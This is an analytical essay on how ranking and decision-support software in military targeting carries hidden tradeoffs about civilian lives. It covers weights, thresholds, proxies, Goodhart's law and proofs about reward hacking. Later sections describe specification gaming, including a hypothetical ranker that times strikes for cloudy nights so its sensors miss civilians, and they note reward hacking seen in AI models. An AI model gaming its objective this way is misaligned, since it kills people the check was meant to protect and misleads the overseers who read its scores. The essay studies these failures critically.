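# How Ranking Systems Carry Unstated Value Tradeoffs into Military Decisions

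## What ranking systems do and where value choices enter

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance, war games and deciding what to attack. Many contain a ranker, which scores candidates, such as people, buildings or ways of carrying out a strike, and puts them in order. Officers rarely have the time or weapons to deal with a whole list, so they tend to work down from the top, and the order can determine who or what they attack. Any such order depends on a view of what matters and how much, including how much civilian lives matter, whether or not anyone has stated it.

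*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees and gradually added more expert knowledge. Developers now use machine learning, training a model on large amounts of data until its outputs fit the patterns in that data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions: describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting troop movements, for instance) and recommending (nominating targets or presenting a best course of action). One system may perform all three. Ranking is most obvious in recommendations, but a filter that shows an analyst fifty reports out of ten thousand also ranks them.

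Once activated, autonomous weapons select and strike targets with no further human input, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on its output. In practice, the difference can be a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, where the operator engages the target in manual mode and the machine does so by itself in auto-fire mode. Policy has focused on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or presents commanders with ranked courses of action. The US has already used such software to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

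### The targeting cycle

Armed forces choose targets through a repeating cycle of staff work, though the details vary between forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US doctrine, divides the cycle into six phases that may overlap. The commander first sets objectives and priorities. Staff then find and research possible targets, check each one against the commander's guidance and the law of war, and draw up a ranked list for the commander's approval. Analysts look for a suitable weapon for each target and estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause. The commander assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results to inform the next cycle. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

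In this scheme, the detailed estimate of civilian harm comes after the first ranking. The phases overlap, so civilian harm could be considered earlier, but a ranker at that stage can order targets by military value alone and leave civilians to a later check. That check may well stop a strike, but it will not bring forward a slightly less valuable target in an empty field if that target was ranked fortieth and nobody reviewed it. Blanchard and Bruun argue more generally that a system for prioritising targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. They add that armed forces reportedly already use AI to nominate and prioritise targets, while its use in setting a commander's overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

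The legal test for civilian harm is proportionality, the rule of war that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit, but some armed forces have added a civilian casualty limit (the US term is non-combatant casualty value), a preset number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. A strike below that limit can still be unlawful. If planners expect a strike to kill three civilians and gain almost nothing, the harm may be excessive even though the limit is five. At least on paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the limit separate from the legal judgment, and rule out deciding on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

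### From data to an ordered list

A ranker starts with data that someone has gathered on each candidate, such as phone records, images or past intelligence reports. The software reduces the data to measurable features, such as how often a person has changed address, and combines the features into a score. It sorts the candidates by score and displays the list, or the top of it, and a person acts on it. Designers build or train the ranker to maximize or minimize a quantity called the objective. People can seldom measure what they really care about, so the objective is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in its place.

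A hypothetical ambulance service shows how a proxy can conflict with the goal it stands for. The service wants to save lives, but the city judges it on average response time, so its dispatch software ranks callers by how soon a crew can reach them. One evening the service has a single ambulance and two callers, one with a sprained ankle four minutes away and one with chest pain twelve minutes away. The crew spends ten minutes with each patient and returns to the station between calls. If the crew goes first to the caller with the sprained ankle, that caller waits 4 minutes and the other waits 30, an average of 17. If it goes first to the caller with chest pain, the waits are 12 minutes for that caller and 38 for the other, an average of 25. The software sends the crew to the sprained ankle first, which lowers the average but makes the caller with chest pain wait 18 minutes longer.

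The first order is clearly better by the software's measure, but it makes someone with a possible heart attack wait an extra eighteen minutes. Nobody at the service decided that a better average justified that delay. The ranker did what its objective requires, so engineers who tested it against that objective would find no fault.

### Five places where a value choice enters

If the ambulance service replaced its crude rule with a more sophisticated one, it would still have to make value choices. These enter in five places: the label, the weights, what the designers leave out, the threshold, and the number of cases staff have to process.

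The label is the outcome or category that a model learns to predict. Suppose the ambulance service trains a model on old calls to pick out the serious ones. Its records have no column for "serious", so the developers use "the hospital admitted the patient". Callers who died before the crew arrived were never admitted, so the model would rate calls like theirs as minor. In targeting, too, the records differ from what the commander wants to know or what matters under the law. Published accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores residents of Gaza, disagree on what the label is. A 2024 Human Rights Watch document on Israeli military software describes a score for suspected membership of an armed group, which the model derives from people the military already suspected. Wood and colleagues describe a score for the likelihood that a person poses a threat. A member who keeps the group's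 accounts might score high for membership but low for threat.

Weights fix how much one consideration counts against another. A table in the US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) shows the issue with unusual clarity, because the whole scoring scheme is on the page. Staff rate a target from 1 to 5 under six headings, whose initials spell CARVER:

- criticality, meaning the target's value
- accessibility
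- recuperability, or how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it
- vulnerability
- effect
- recognizability

Civilians appear only under "effect", where a 5 means a favourable impact on them and a 1 means an assured adverse one. The manual's table gives no rule for combining the six ratings. If staff add them up, a target with the worst rating for civilians that is easy to recognise scores the same as one with the best rating for civilians that is extremely hard to recognise, if their other ratings match. It is hard to imagine an officer defending that tradeoff aloud, but equal weights produce it. In a trained model, nobody writes the weights down, because training sets them to whatever values best reproduce the label.

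Leaving a consideration out of a ranking has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers a case in which software correctly identifies enemy combatants, whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but misses morally important facts that bear on whether they should. A standard example in the philosophy of war is the "naked soldier", an enemy caught bathing or otherwise defenceless. People can also be missing from the data. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that checks a target area for civilians but fails to detect wheelchair users because its training data contained too few of them. The estimate of civilian harm would then be too low. This kind of error is common in machine learning.

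Value choices also enter through the threshold, the score above which users act on a candidate. Lowering it catches more of the people or things they are looking for, but also more of those they are not, so its level reflects how many false matches they will accept to avoid missing a real one. Officers reportedly set the threshold for Lavender themselves. In other cases, capacity determines the cutoff. When a draft target list is longer than the available forces can handle, US staff draw what the Joint Chiefs call a cut line across it to mark the targets that forces will most likely engage. The line is only an estimate based on resources, and staff should already have validated every target on the list. But if a force doubles its aircraft, the line moves down, and this can happen without anyone reconsidering whether the targets further down are worth the harm.

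The number of recommendations a reviewer must check is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the software. On a ten-hour shift, a reviewer can spend twenty minutes on each of thirty recommendations but only two minutes on each of three hundred, so slow checks, such as finding a second source, will be hard to keep up. US doctrine already limits the use of one such check, vetting, in which intelligence agencies help confirm what a target is and does. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from high-risk targets. This seems sensible, but it is also a decision about which errors to risk.

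Heavy caseloads may also contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it. Human Rights Watch links over-reliance on software to pressure to produce many targets quickly, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a passive approver. These are plausible warnings, not measurements, and *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is still limited.

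### Who chose the tradeoff

It matters a good deal whether anyone chose the tradeoff behind a ranked list and whether the users know about it. The list looks the same on a screen however the tradeoff came about.

Sometimes nobody deliberately chose the value tradeoff in a ranking system, as with the ambulance queue. Bruun and Bo imagine a targeting system whose designers treat the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is an enemy fighter, without considering that migrant workers also use them heavily. The designers believe they are only describing fighters, but in effect they have accepted more danger to migrant workers in return for finding more fighters, without realizing it.

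Sometimes designers choose a tradeoff deliberately, but users don't know about it. Suppose the engineers at the ambulance software firm decide that one missed heart attack is as bad as twenty wasted journeys, and they put the figure in a settings file that dispatchers never open. The figure may be reasonable, but a dispatcher who has never seen it cannot object to it, or correct for it on a night when wasted journeys would leave half the city without cover. The same can happen with targeting software. Blanchard and Bruun explain that developers may have to settle generalised target types or models during design, well before any commander uses the system.

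Commanders sometimes make value choices openly. A commander who tells the staff to put air defences ahead of bridges has done so, as has one who announces a high civilian casualty limit. Critics may consider the choice wrong or even criminal, but the software has not concealed it. A high civilian death toll is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that software concealed a value choice.

An officer who sets a system's threshold knows the number, but he doesn't know the tradeoff it involves unless someone has told him how many civilians the system will wrongly flag at that threshold.

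The term "unstated tradeoff" covers both tradeoffs that nobody chose and tradeoffs that designers chose without telling users. Such tradeoffs are not necessarily bad. Bruun and Bo grant that military staff acted on unexamined assumptions long before AI, but they worry that AI's speed, scale and opacity leave less chance of catching them. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect decision-support systems to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

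To show that a military ranker carries an unstated tradeoff, an investigator has to find out what the ranker gives up in return for what, and what its users knew. Identifying the tradeoff requires access to the score, or to enough of its results to infer how it works. Establishing what users knew requires documents or testimony. Armed forces keep much of this secret, and Wood and colleagues concede that some discussion of military systems has to rely on educated guesswork. They also caution that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, so a finding about a hospital's ranking software or a chatbot applies to a targeting system only to the extent that the two work alike.

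## The mathematics of weights, thresholds and proxies

An investigator who can read a ranker's scoring formula can calculate how much of one feature it trades for another. The simplest kind of formula, an additive one, multiplies each feature of a candidate by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose software ranks supply depots by awarding 3 points for each day of fuel in stock and 1 point for each kilometre between the depot and the front. A depot with one day's less fuel gets the same score if it is three kilometres further from the front, so the weights imply that a day of fuel is worth three kilometres of distance. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so doubling all of them changes the scores but not the order.

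A feature that the formula leaves out has a weight of zero, so any gain in a weighted feature, however small, outweighs it. The depot software does not count whether a site is in a town, so it will rank a site in a town above one in a forest for an advantage of a few hundred metres.

### Implied prices

In an invented example, a ranker scores three strike options. Option A has a military value of 90 points, and planners expect it to kill 12 civilians. Option B has a value of 70 points with 1 expected death, and Option C has a value of 60 with none. The table shows their scores when the ranker subtracts 0, 2 or 5 points for each expected death.

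| Option | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score at 0 points per death | Score at 2 points | Score at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 90 | 66 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 70 | 68 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ranking by value alone gives the order A, B, C. Subtracting 2 points per death gives B, A, C, and subtracting 5 gives B, C, A.

Someone who sees only the order can work backwards to estimate w, the number of points deducted for each death. A ranks above B only when 90 − 12w is greater than 70 − w, which means that w is below 20/11, or about 1.8. An order with A first is therefore consistent with a w of zero or 1.5, but not 2. The order B, A, C narrows w to between about 1.8 and 2.5. The order A, C, B fits no value of w, because A ranks above C only if w is below 2.5, and C ranks above B only if w is above 10. An investigator who found that order would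 know that the ranker was counting something else.

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) applies this reasoning to programmes that hand out benefits by score. Each ranking yields a set of inequalities, from which the method estimates how much the programme values different recipients and outcomes. If a programme passes over households that would gain a great deal and picks ones that would gain little, it implicitly gives more weight to the households it picked. The method depends on a good estimate of what each household would gain. To use it on strikes, an investigator would need the expected deaths for every option on the list, including those nobody carried out. A weight of 1.8 points per death also means little until someone explains what 20 points of military value represents in practice.

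A limit on civilian deaths affects a ranking differently from a weight on each death. With a limit of 15, all three options pass, and a ranker that sorts them by military value still puts A first, treating 0 deaths and 12 deaths alike. With a limit of 10, A is excluded, although it would have ranked first had planners expected two fewer deaths. Under that limit, the first ten deaths have no effect on an option's rank, and no amount of military value can make up for an eleventh.

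Someone normally has to choose the weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), which the US Department of Defense partly funded, proposed calculating them from simulations. Commanders may want to test far more simulated scenarios than people could judge one by one, so the method weights each ethical attribute according to how its scores vary between runs. Akay, Tolley and Abbass reason that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they do little to tell scenarios apart and should count for less. But an additive score already allows for this. If one option kills 100 people and another kills 101, a penalty of 2 points per death separates them by only 2 points. Reducing the weight as well makes the extra death count for less because the other option was also very deadly.

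In the paper's example, the choice of weighting method reverses the ranking of two synthetic scenarios in which an autonomous weapon might operate. The first scenario has average scores of 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second has 8 and 10. Two of the three methods gave force protection 54% and 50% of the weight, which ranked the first scenario higher. The third gave it 7%, which ranked the second higher. Between the 54% and 7% weightings, the force protection needed to offset the loss of one point of proportionality rises from about 0.9 points to about 13.

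None of these figures measures how much proportionality matters. The 7% came from a formula that gives an attribute more weight the further the simulations depart from an expert's expectations, so an attribute whose simulated results matched those expectations perfectly would get no weight. The 50% came from a formula that always returns equal weights when there are only two attributes, whatever the simulation results. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has approved the scales beforehand and will make the final choice, and they conclude from the reversal that human judgement is needed. But they also suggest that an autonomous system could derive weights this way before deciding whether to fire.

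### What a threshold implies

Other rankers estimate the probability that a candidate belongs to some category, such as enemy fighters, and users act on everyone above a threshold. We can calculate the implied value tradeoff here too if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 people with a score of 0.8 are fighters.

Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter. Let c_FP be the cost of acting against someone who is not one (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of leaving a real fighter alone (a false negative). Acting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding back is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting costs less when

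(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Users who act only on scores above a threshold t are behaving as though a wrong action were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed one. A threshold of 0.8 implies 4 times as bad, and a threshold of 0.6 implies 1.5 times. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when they wanted more targets. An officer who lowers a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 may not think he is revising the value of a civilian life, but unless he has changed his view of how bad one error is relative to the other, at least one of the two settings was wrong.

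Medical researchers make this conversion routinely. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating every patient whose risk of disease is 5% or more, which implies that an untreated case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold in advance, after talking to clinicians and patients, and to consider a range because one figure is unlikely to suit everyone. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, states outright how it weighs the two kinds of error, so a surgeon who disagrees can dispute the ratio. Its main results treat a missed case as half as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of two-thirds, and it lists in advance six other ratios to test.

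Calculating a threshold requires both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that omit one of them, such as a question that gives the price of insuring a machine but not the cost of an uninsured breakdown. The correct answer is to report the probability of a breakdown, point out the missing cost and make no decision. Software that recommends an action anyway is using some ratio of the two costs, whether or not anyone supplied it. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) argues that developers who set a threshold should tell the doctor, judge or manager who relies on the system about it.

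The simple rule is incomplete because, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains, the right threshold depends on the value of all four possible outcomes, including the two correct decisions. This matters for air strikes because hitting a real fighter can also kill the people next door. Suppose that stopping a fighter is worth 2 units and killing the wrong person does 8 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If planners expect the strike to do 1 unit of harm to neighbours as well, hitting a fighter gains only 1 unit and hitting the wrong person does 9 units of harm, so the threshold rises to 0.9. If the expected harm to neighbours is 2 units, even a strike on someone who is certainly a fighter would only break even. Using a single threshold for a whole list therefore treats every target as equally valuable and as having the same number of people nearby.

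### How a quota moves the threshold

When a headquarters asks for a number of targets per day, the quota sets a score threshold, as the cut line on a US target list does. The threshold is the score of the last person whom staff reach. In an invented example, calibrated scores average 0.9 among the top 20 people, 0.7 among the next 30 and 0.5 among the 50 after that.

| Daily quota | Score of the last person reached | How bad a wrong action is, relative to a missed one | Expected wrong actions |
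|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 4 times | 2 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 11 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 times | 36 |

Raising the quota from 20 to 50 multiplies the number of targets by 2.5 and the number of mistakes by 5.5. At a quota of 100, staff act as though striking the wrong person were less serious than missing a fighter, although nobody has proposed that policy.

The threshold can also fall while the quota stays the same. If staff deal with the top 20 people on Monday and no new names arrive, Tuesday's 20 will score between 0.6 and 0.8. To keep the threshold at 0.8, the headquarters would have to accept days with no targets.

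A commander may have weighed the errors and decided that 50 targets a day is right. The implied ratio is the ratio at which a given cutoff would make sense, and it does not prove that anyone weighs the errors that way. An investigator can, however, ask the commander whether he or she accepts it.

### When the scores are not calibrated

The calculation fails if a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance, and many scores are not probabilities. A resemblance score of 80 out of 100, for example, gives no reason to expect that 80 of every 100 people with that score are fighters, though it may look like a probability on a screen.

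A well-calibrated model can lose its calibration when it is used on a different population. Suppose developers train a model on records in which half the people are fighters, then run it on a city where one person in fifty is. In the training data, a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that the person was a fighter. The city has 49 other people for each fighter, so if the evidence is equally informative there, the odds drop to 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. Users who act at a displayed score of 0.8 believe they are treating a wrong strike as 4 times as bad as a missed fighter, but they are treating a missed fighter as about 12 times as bad as a wrong strike.

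Errors can also be concentrated in one group. A model may be right on average but score migrant workers at 0.8 when their true probability is 0.5, perhaps because of the prepaid phones in Bruun and Bo's example. The implied ratio is then 4 for everyone else but only 1 for them. *Fairness in machine learning* notes that miscalibration can have the same effect as setting different thresholds for different people, and here that would happen without anyone changing the settings.

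Poor calibration doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If a model inflates every score by the same amount, the order stays the same and a daily quota selects the same people, but users can't tell from the scores how many mistakes to expect. To find out, someone has to establish the truth about a sample of candidates at each score level, including people nobody acted on, which is difficult even in a hospital and likely harder in a war.

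### Inductive risk and the case for reporting only probabilities

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists, because that work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Where to set that threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

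Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, and the vet can reasonably settle for weaker evidence that it is safe. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch, its standard of evidence cannot suit both of them. Jeffrey argued that it should instead give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide. On this view, values enter only when someone acts on the analyst's probabilities.

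Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9 before reporting it, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view faced great, possibly fatal difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not have, and it looked nothing like ordinary science, whose textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

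Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised the more practical objection that judgements about errors enter well before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to lax regulation, while one who calls them all cancerous may burden industry unnecessarily. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved this, because the heavily dosed livers showed other visible damage. Any cancer risk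 later calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified the growths.

Douglas does not claim that values count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. And when there is almost no chance of error, the consequences of an error hardly matter.

The dispute over Rudner's argument continues. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that research involves tradeoffs that no formal method can settle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to tests of machine-learning models. Researchers may wrongly conclude from a test that software can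 predict people's lives, or that it cannot, and the two errors would harm different people.

Jeffrey's proposal would improve many decision-support systems. If software reported a calibrated probability for each person, with no cutoff or recommendation, users could set a threshold to suit the case, requiring more certainty for a bomb than for a second look by a drone.

A ranker also puts the people in order, and sorting them by probability makes sense only if the consequences are the same for everyone on the list. A cook in a crowded apartment block may have a probability of 0.9 and a senior commander alone on a road 0.85, so sorting by probability puts the cook first. If the screen shows only the top fifty names, the software has also applied a threshold before the user sees anything.

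Douglas's objection also applies here. A trained model estimates the probability that a person would be labelled a fighter, and someone had to decide who got that label in the training data. They had to decide, for example, whether to count police officers, or a man who had once stored weapons for his cousin. Like the pathologists, whoever labelled the borderline cases had to favour one kind of error, either counting civilians as fighters or counting fighters as civilians. An officer cannot undo that choice by setting a threshold afterwards.

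A version of Jeffrey's proposal could apply to strike options too. The software could list military value and expected deaths in separate columns without combining them. None of the options A, B and C is better than another on both counts, so the commander would see all three and have to choose. This is quite practical with two columns, but Akay and colleagues consider it infeasible when there are too many attributes, which is why designers turn to weights.

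### Goodhart's law

The military values of 90, 70 and 60 in the example, treated as accurate so far, would in practice be proxies. In the 1950s military analysts already called the difficulty of choosing a good measure the criterion problem, a phrase from the economist Charles Hitch. A further difficulty arises once people start to rely on the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

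They call the simplest one regressional. If a proxy equals the real goal plus some random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which works imperfectly because tall players are better on average but the tallest is probably not the best. Suppose that military values average 50 and that error accounts for half of the variation between scores. If values and errors are normally distributed, an option that scores 90 has an expected true value of only 70, one that scores 70 has 60, and one that scores 60 has 55. The order is unchanged, but option A is now worth only 10 points more than B for its 11 extra deaths, so A should come first only if each death counts for less than 0.9 points, rather than 1.8. Planners who use the raw scores will accept too many deaths for the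 military value they gain. They can correct for this by discounting high scores, provided someone has estimated how large the errors are.

Extremal failures are harder to foresee because tests on ordinary cases would not reveal them. A relationship that holds over the usual range may break down at the extremes, where a ranker finds its top candidates. Suppose that people who phone several known fighters each week are often fighters themselves. The person who phones the most fighters may still be someone who repairs their phones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow the normal bell curve, selecting the highest scores brings diminishing benefits but does no harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, a higher score among the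 top scorers goes with a lower true value.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure directly and so breaks its link with the goal. A headquarters that judges enemy activity by radio traffic might bomb the transmitters. Traffic would fall, but the fighters could switch to couriers and carry on as before.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In war, the people on the list have a strong reason to manipulate the ranking. If fighters learn that changing phones often raises their scores, they can keep one phone for longer or pass their old phones to neighbours, whose scores then rise.

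### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimize in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The system learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation, which may involve chance. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy can do better than another by the proxy but worse by the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and switching to a policy that does better by the proxy never lowers the true reward.

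The three strike options show how demanding this is. Suppose that each civilian death should subtract 1 point from an option's score, and the ranker ignores deaths. The true scores are 78 for A, 69 for B and 60 for C, so the ranker's order, A, B, C, is still correct. Now suppose that the commander faces the same three options on each of ten days and can choose differently each day. Choosing A on four days and C on six gives a total value of 720 and 48 deaths. Choosing B every day gives 700 and 10 deaths. The mixture scores higher on the ranker's measure, by 720 to 700, but B is better on the true measure, by 690 to 672. Ignoring deaths did not change the order of the three options, but it leads to 38 more deaths when the commander can combine them.

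Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system may choose any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it scores every policy the same. This is because expected reward is linear, so mixing two actions mixes their rewards in the same proportions. If two nontrivial linear rewards order the policies differently, they will rank some pair of mixtures in opposite orders. The result still holds when the system may choose only among policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only among those that leave very little to chance.

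The result changes when the set of policies is finite, which is closer to the case of a fixed list. Every true reward then has at least one proxy that differs from it, is not trivial and cannot be hacked. The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a designer has found one. On the strike list, ranking by value alone is safe if the true weight of a death is at most 20/11 points, and unsafe above that. To know that the ranking is safe, a designer would have to settle this weight, which the ranker leaves out.

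These proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The definition of hackability is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny and no system would ever find the reversal, so hackable proxies often do no harm in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people usually worry about. It covers only proxies that track the goal reasonably well under some existing policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy achieves the goal less well than that policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and describes it as less strict than Skalse's. For a targeting system, the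 existing policy might be the choices that human planners made before they had the software.

The theorem undermines the common assumption that a measure which matches human judgement on a set of test cases will keep matching it when a system has more freedom to combine and vary its actions. It does not prove that any military ranker causes harm, because officers mostly see finite sets of candidates, for which safe proxies exist.

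### Incomplete objectives and loopholes

Skalse's definition covers two kinds of failure that need different remedies. A ranker that ignores civilian deaths and puts A first correctly optimizes an incomplete objective, as the ambulance software did. Anyone who reads the formula can see what is missing, and the designers can add a term for deaths, though they then have to choose how much weight to give it.

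In specification gaming, by contrast, a system scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of following the course. Suppose that a ranker subtracts 5 points for each civilian its sensors detect, and that it can also propose the time of a strike. It might learn to schedule option A for nights when cloud hides the twelve people in the building. The number of civilians detected falls to zero, the score returns to 90, and A moves from last place to first. Reading the formula would reassure an investigator, because it includes a large penalty for civilians. Someone would have to compare the sensor counts with the number of people who were actually there to discover the problem.

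A system can exploit a loophole like this only if it can generate its own options, choose times and places, or learn from repeated feedback. Researchers have observed reward hacking in AI models trained with repeated feedback. Software that only sorts a fixed list with a fixed formula cannot change the world to improve its score, but it can still rank items highly because of errors in the data. If cloud hides the people in some buildings and not in others, the buildings with hidden people will rise to the top, even though the software has learned nothing about clouds.

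## How military analysts chose their measures, 1940s to 1960s

Military analysts argued about incomplete objectives long before anyone trained a model to find targets. Many of their reports and memos survive, so historians can often tell which measures the analysts chose, what those measures left out and who objected.

### Simple measures in wartime

Operations research, the use of science and mathematics to improve military operations, grew quickly during the Second World War. The Royal Air Force began attaching scientists to its main commands in 1940. *The Question of What to Target* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) describes one of their findings, about bomber crews who swerved over the target to protect themselves. Swerving did not make the bombers less likely to be hit, but it made collisions more likely and bombing less accurate. If the bombs missed, crews might have to return and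 face the same risk again. The analysts therefore counted the danger involved in destroying the target, not just the danger on a single run that concerned the crews.

In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), Charles Hitch recalled another typical problem, choosing a formation for bombers attacking deep inside Germany. Hitch was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that the US Army Air Forces had set up in 1945 to advise them on air warfare. He thought the right measure was obviously the number of aircraft lost for a given amount of destruction. The type and number of aircraft, the bombs, the targets and the enemy's defences were all fixed, so analysts had at most sixteen cases to compare.

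The measure was simple because someone else had already decided what to bomb and how badly to damage it. It had no term for the people living near the target. A formation that bombed more accurately might have spared some of them, but analysts using this measure would have given it no credit for that.

### Which German targets came first

A commander who knew how to hit an oil refinery still had to decide whether to hit it before a railway yard. In early 1944 the Allies had to decide how to use their heavy bombers to prepare for the invasion of Normandy. British planners, drawing on the bombing of Italy, wanted to attack the railways of northern France. American planners preferred German oil, on the advice of the Enemy Objectives Unit, a group of civilian economists and lawyers attached to the US Eighth Air Force. They expected the loss of oil to bring the whole German war machine to a halt.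 General Eisenhower chose the railways in March because that plan seemed likely to produce results sooner.

Both sides had studied the same data on the German economy. They disagreed partly about facts, since nobody knew how well either kind of attack would work. They also disagreed about how soon the results had to arrive, which was a question of priorities, and Eisenhower settled it openly. Historians still disagree about the factual question. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites one who studied German railway records and backs the rail plan, because trains carried the coal the economy depended on. It cites another who studied intercepted German signals and backs the oil plan. One of the American planners later argued that electricity should have come first.

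Whether the whole bombing campaign succeeded also depends on the measure, according to *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017), a history published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith judged the campaign a failure, mainly because German war production took so long to fall. Watts points to other effects, such as the third of Germany's war effort that went into air defence. He also argues that the Allies won control of the air by killing experienced pilots, whom Germany could not replace as fast as it replaced aircraft. In March 1944 alone, the Germans lost 56% of their available fighters. A planner who ranked targets by lost production would have had reason to move aircraft factories down the list, even though Germany was losing pilots it would need in June when its fighters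 defended those factories.

### The criterion problem

After the war RAND took on larger questions, such as which bombers the Air Force should develop for the next decade. Hitch pointed out that an analysis with ten factors has more than a thousand cases to compare if each factor can take only two values, and more than a million if each can take four. Analysts couldn't examine every case, so they had to leave factors out, mostly by judgement. Hitch thought that most failed analyses went wrong at this step.

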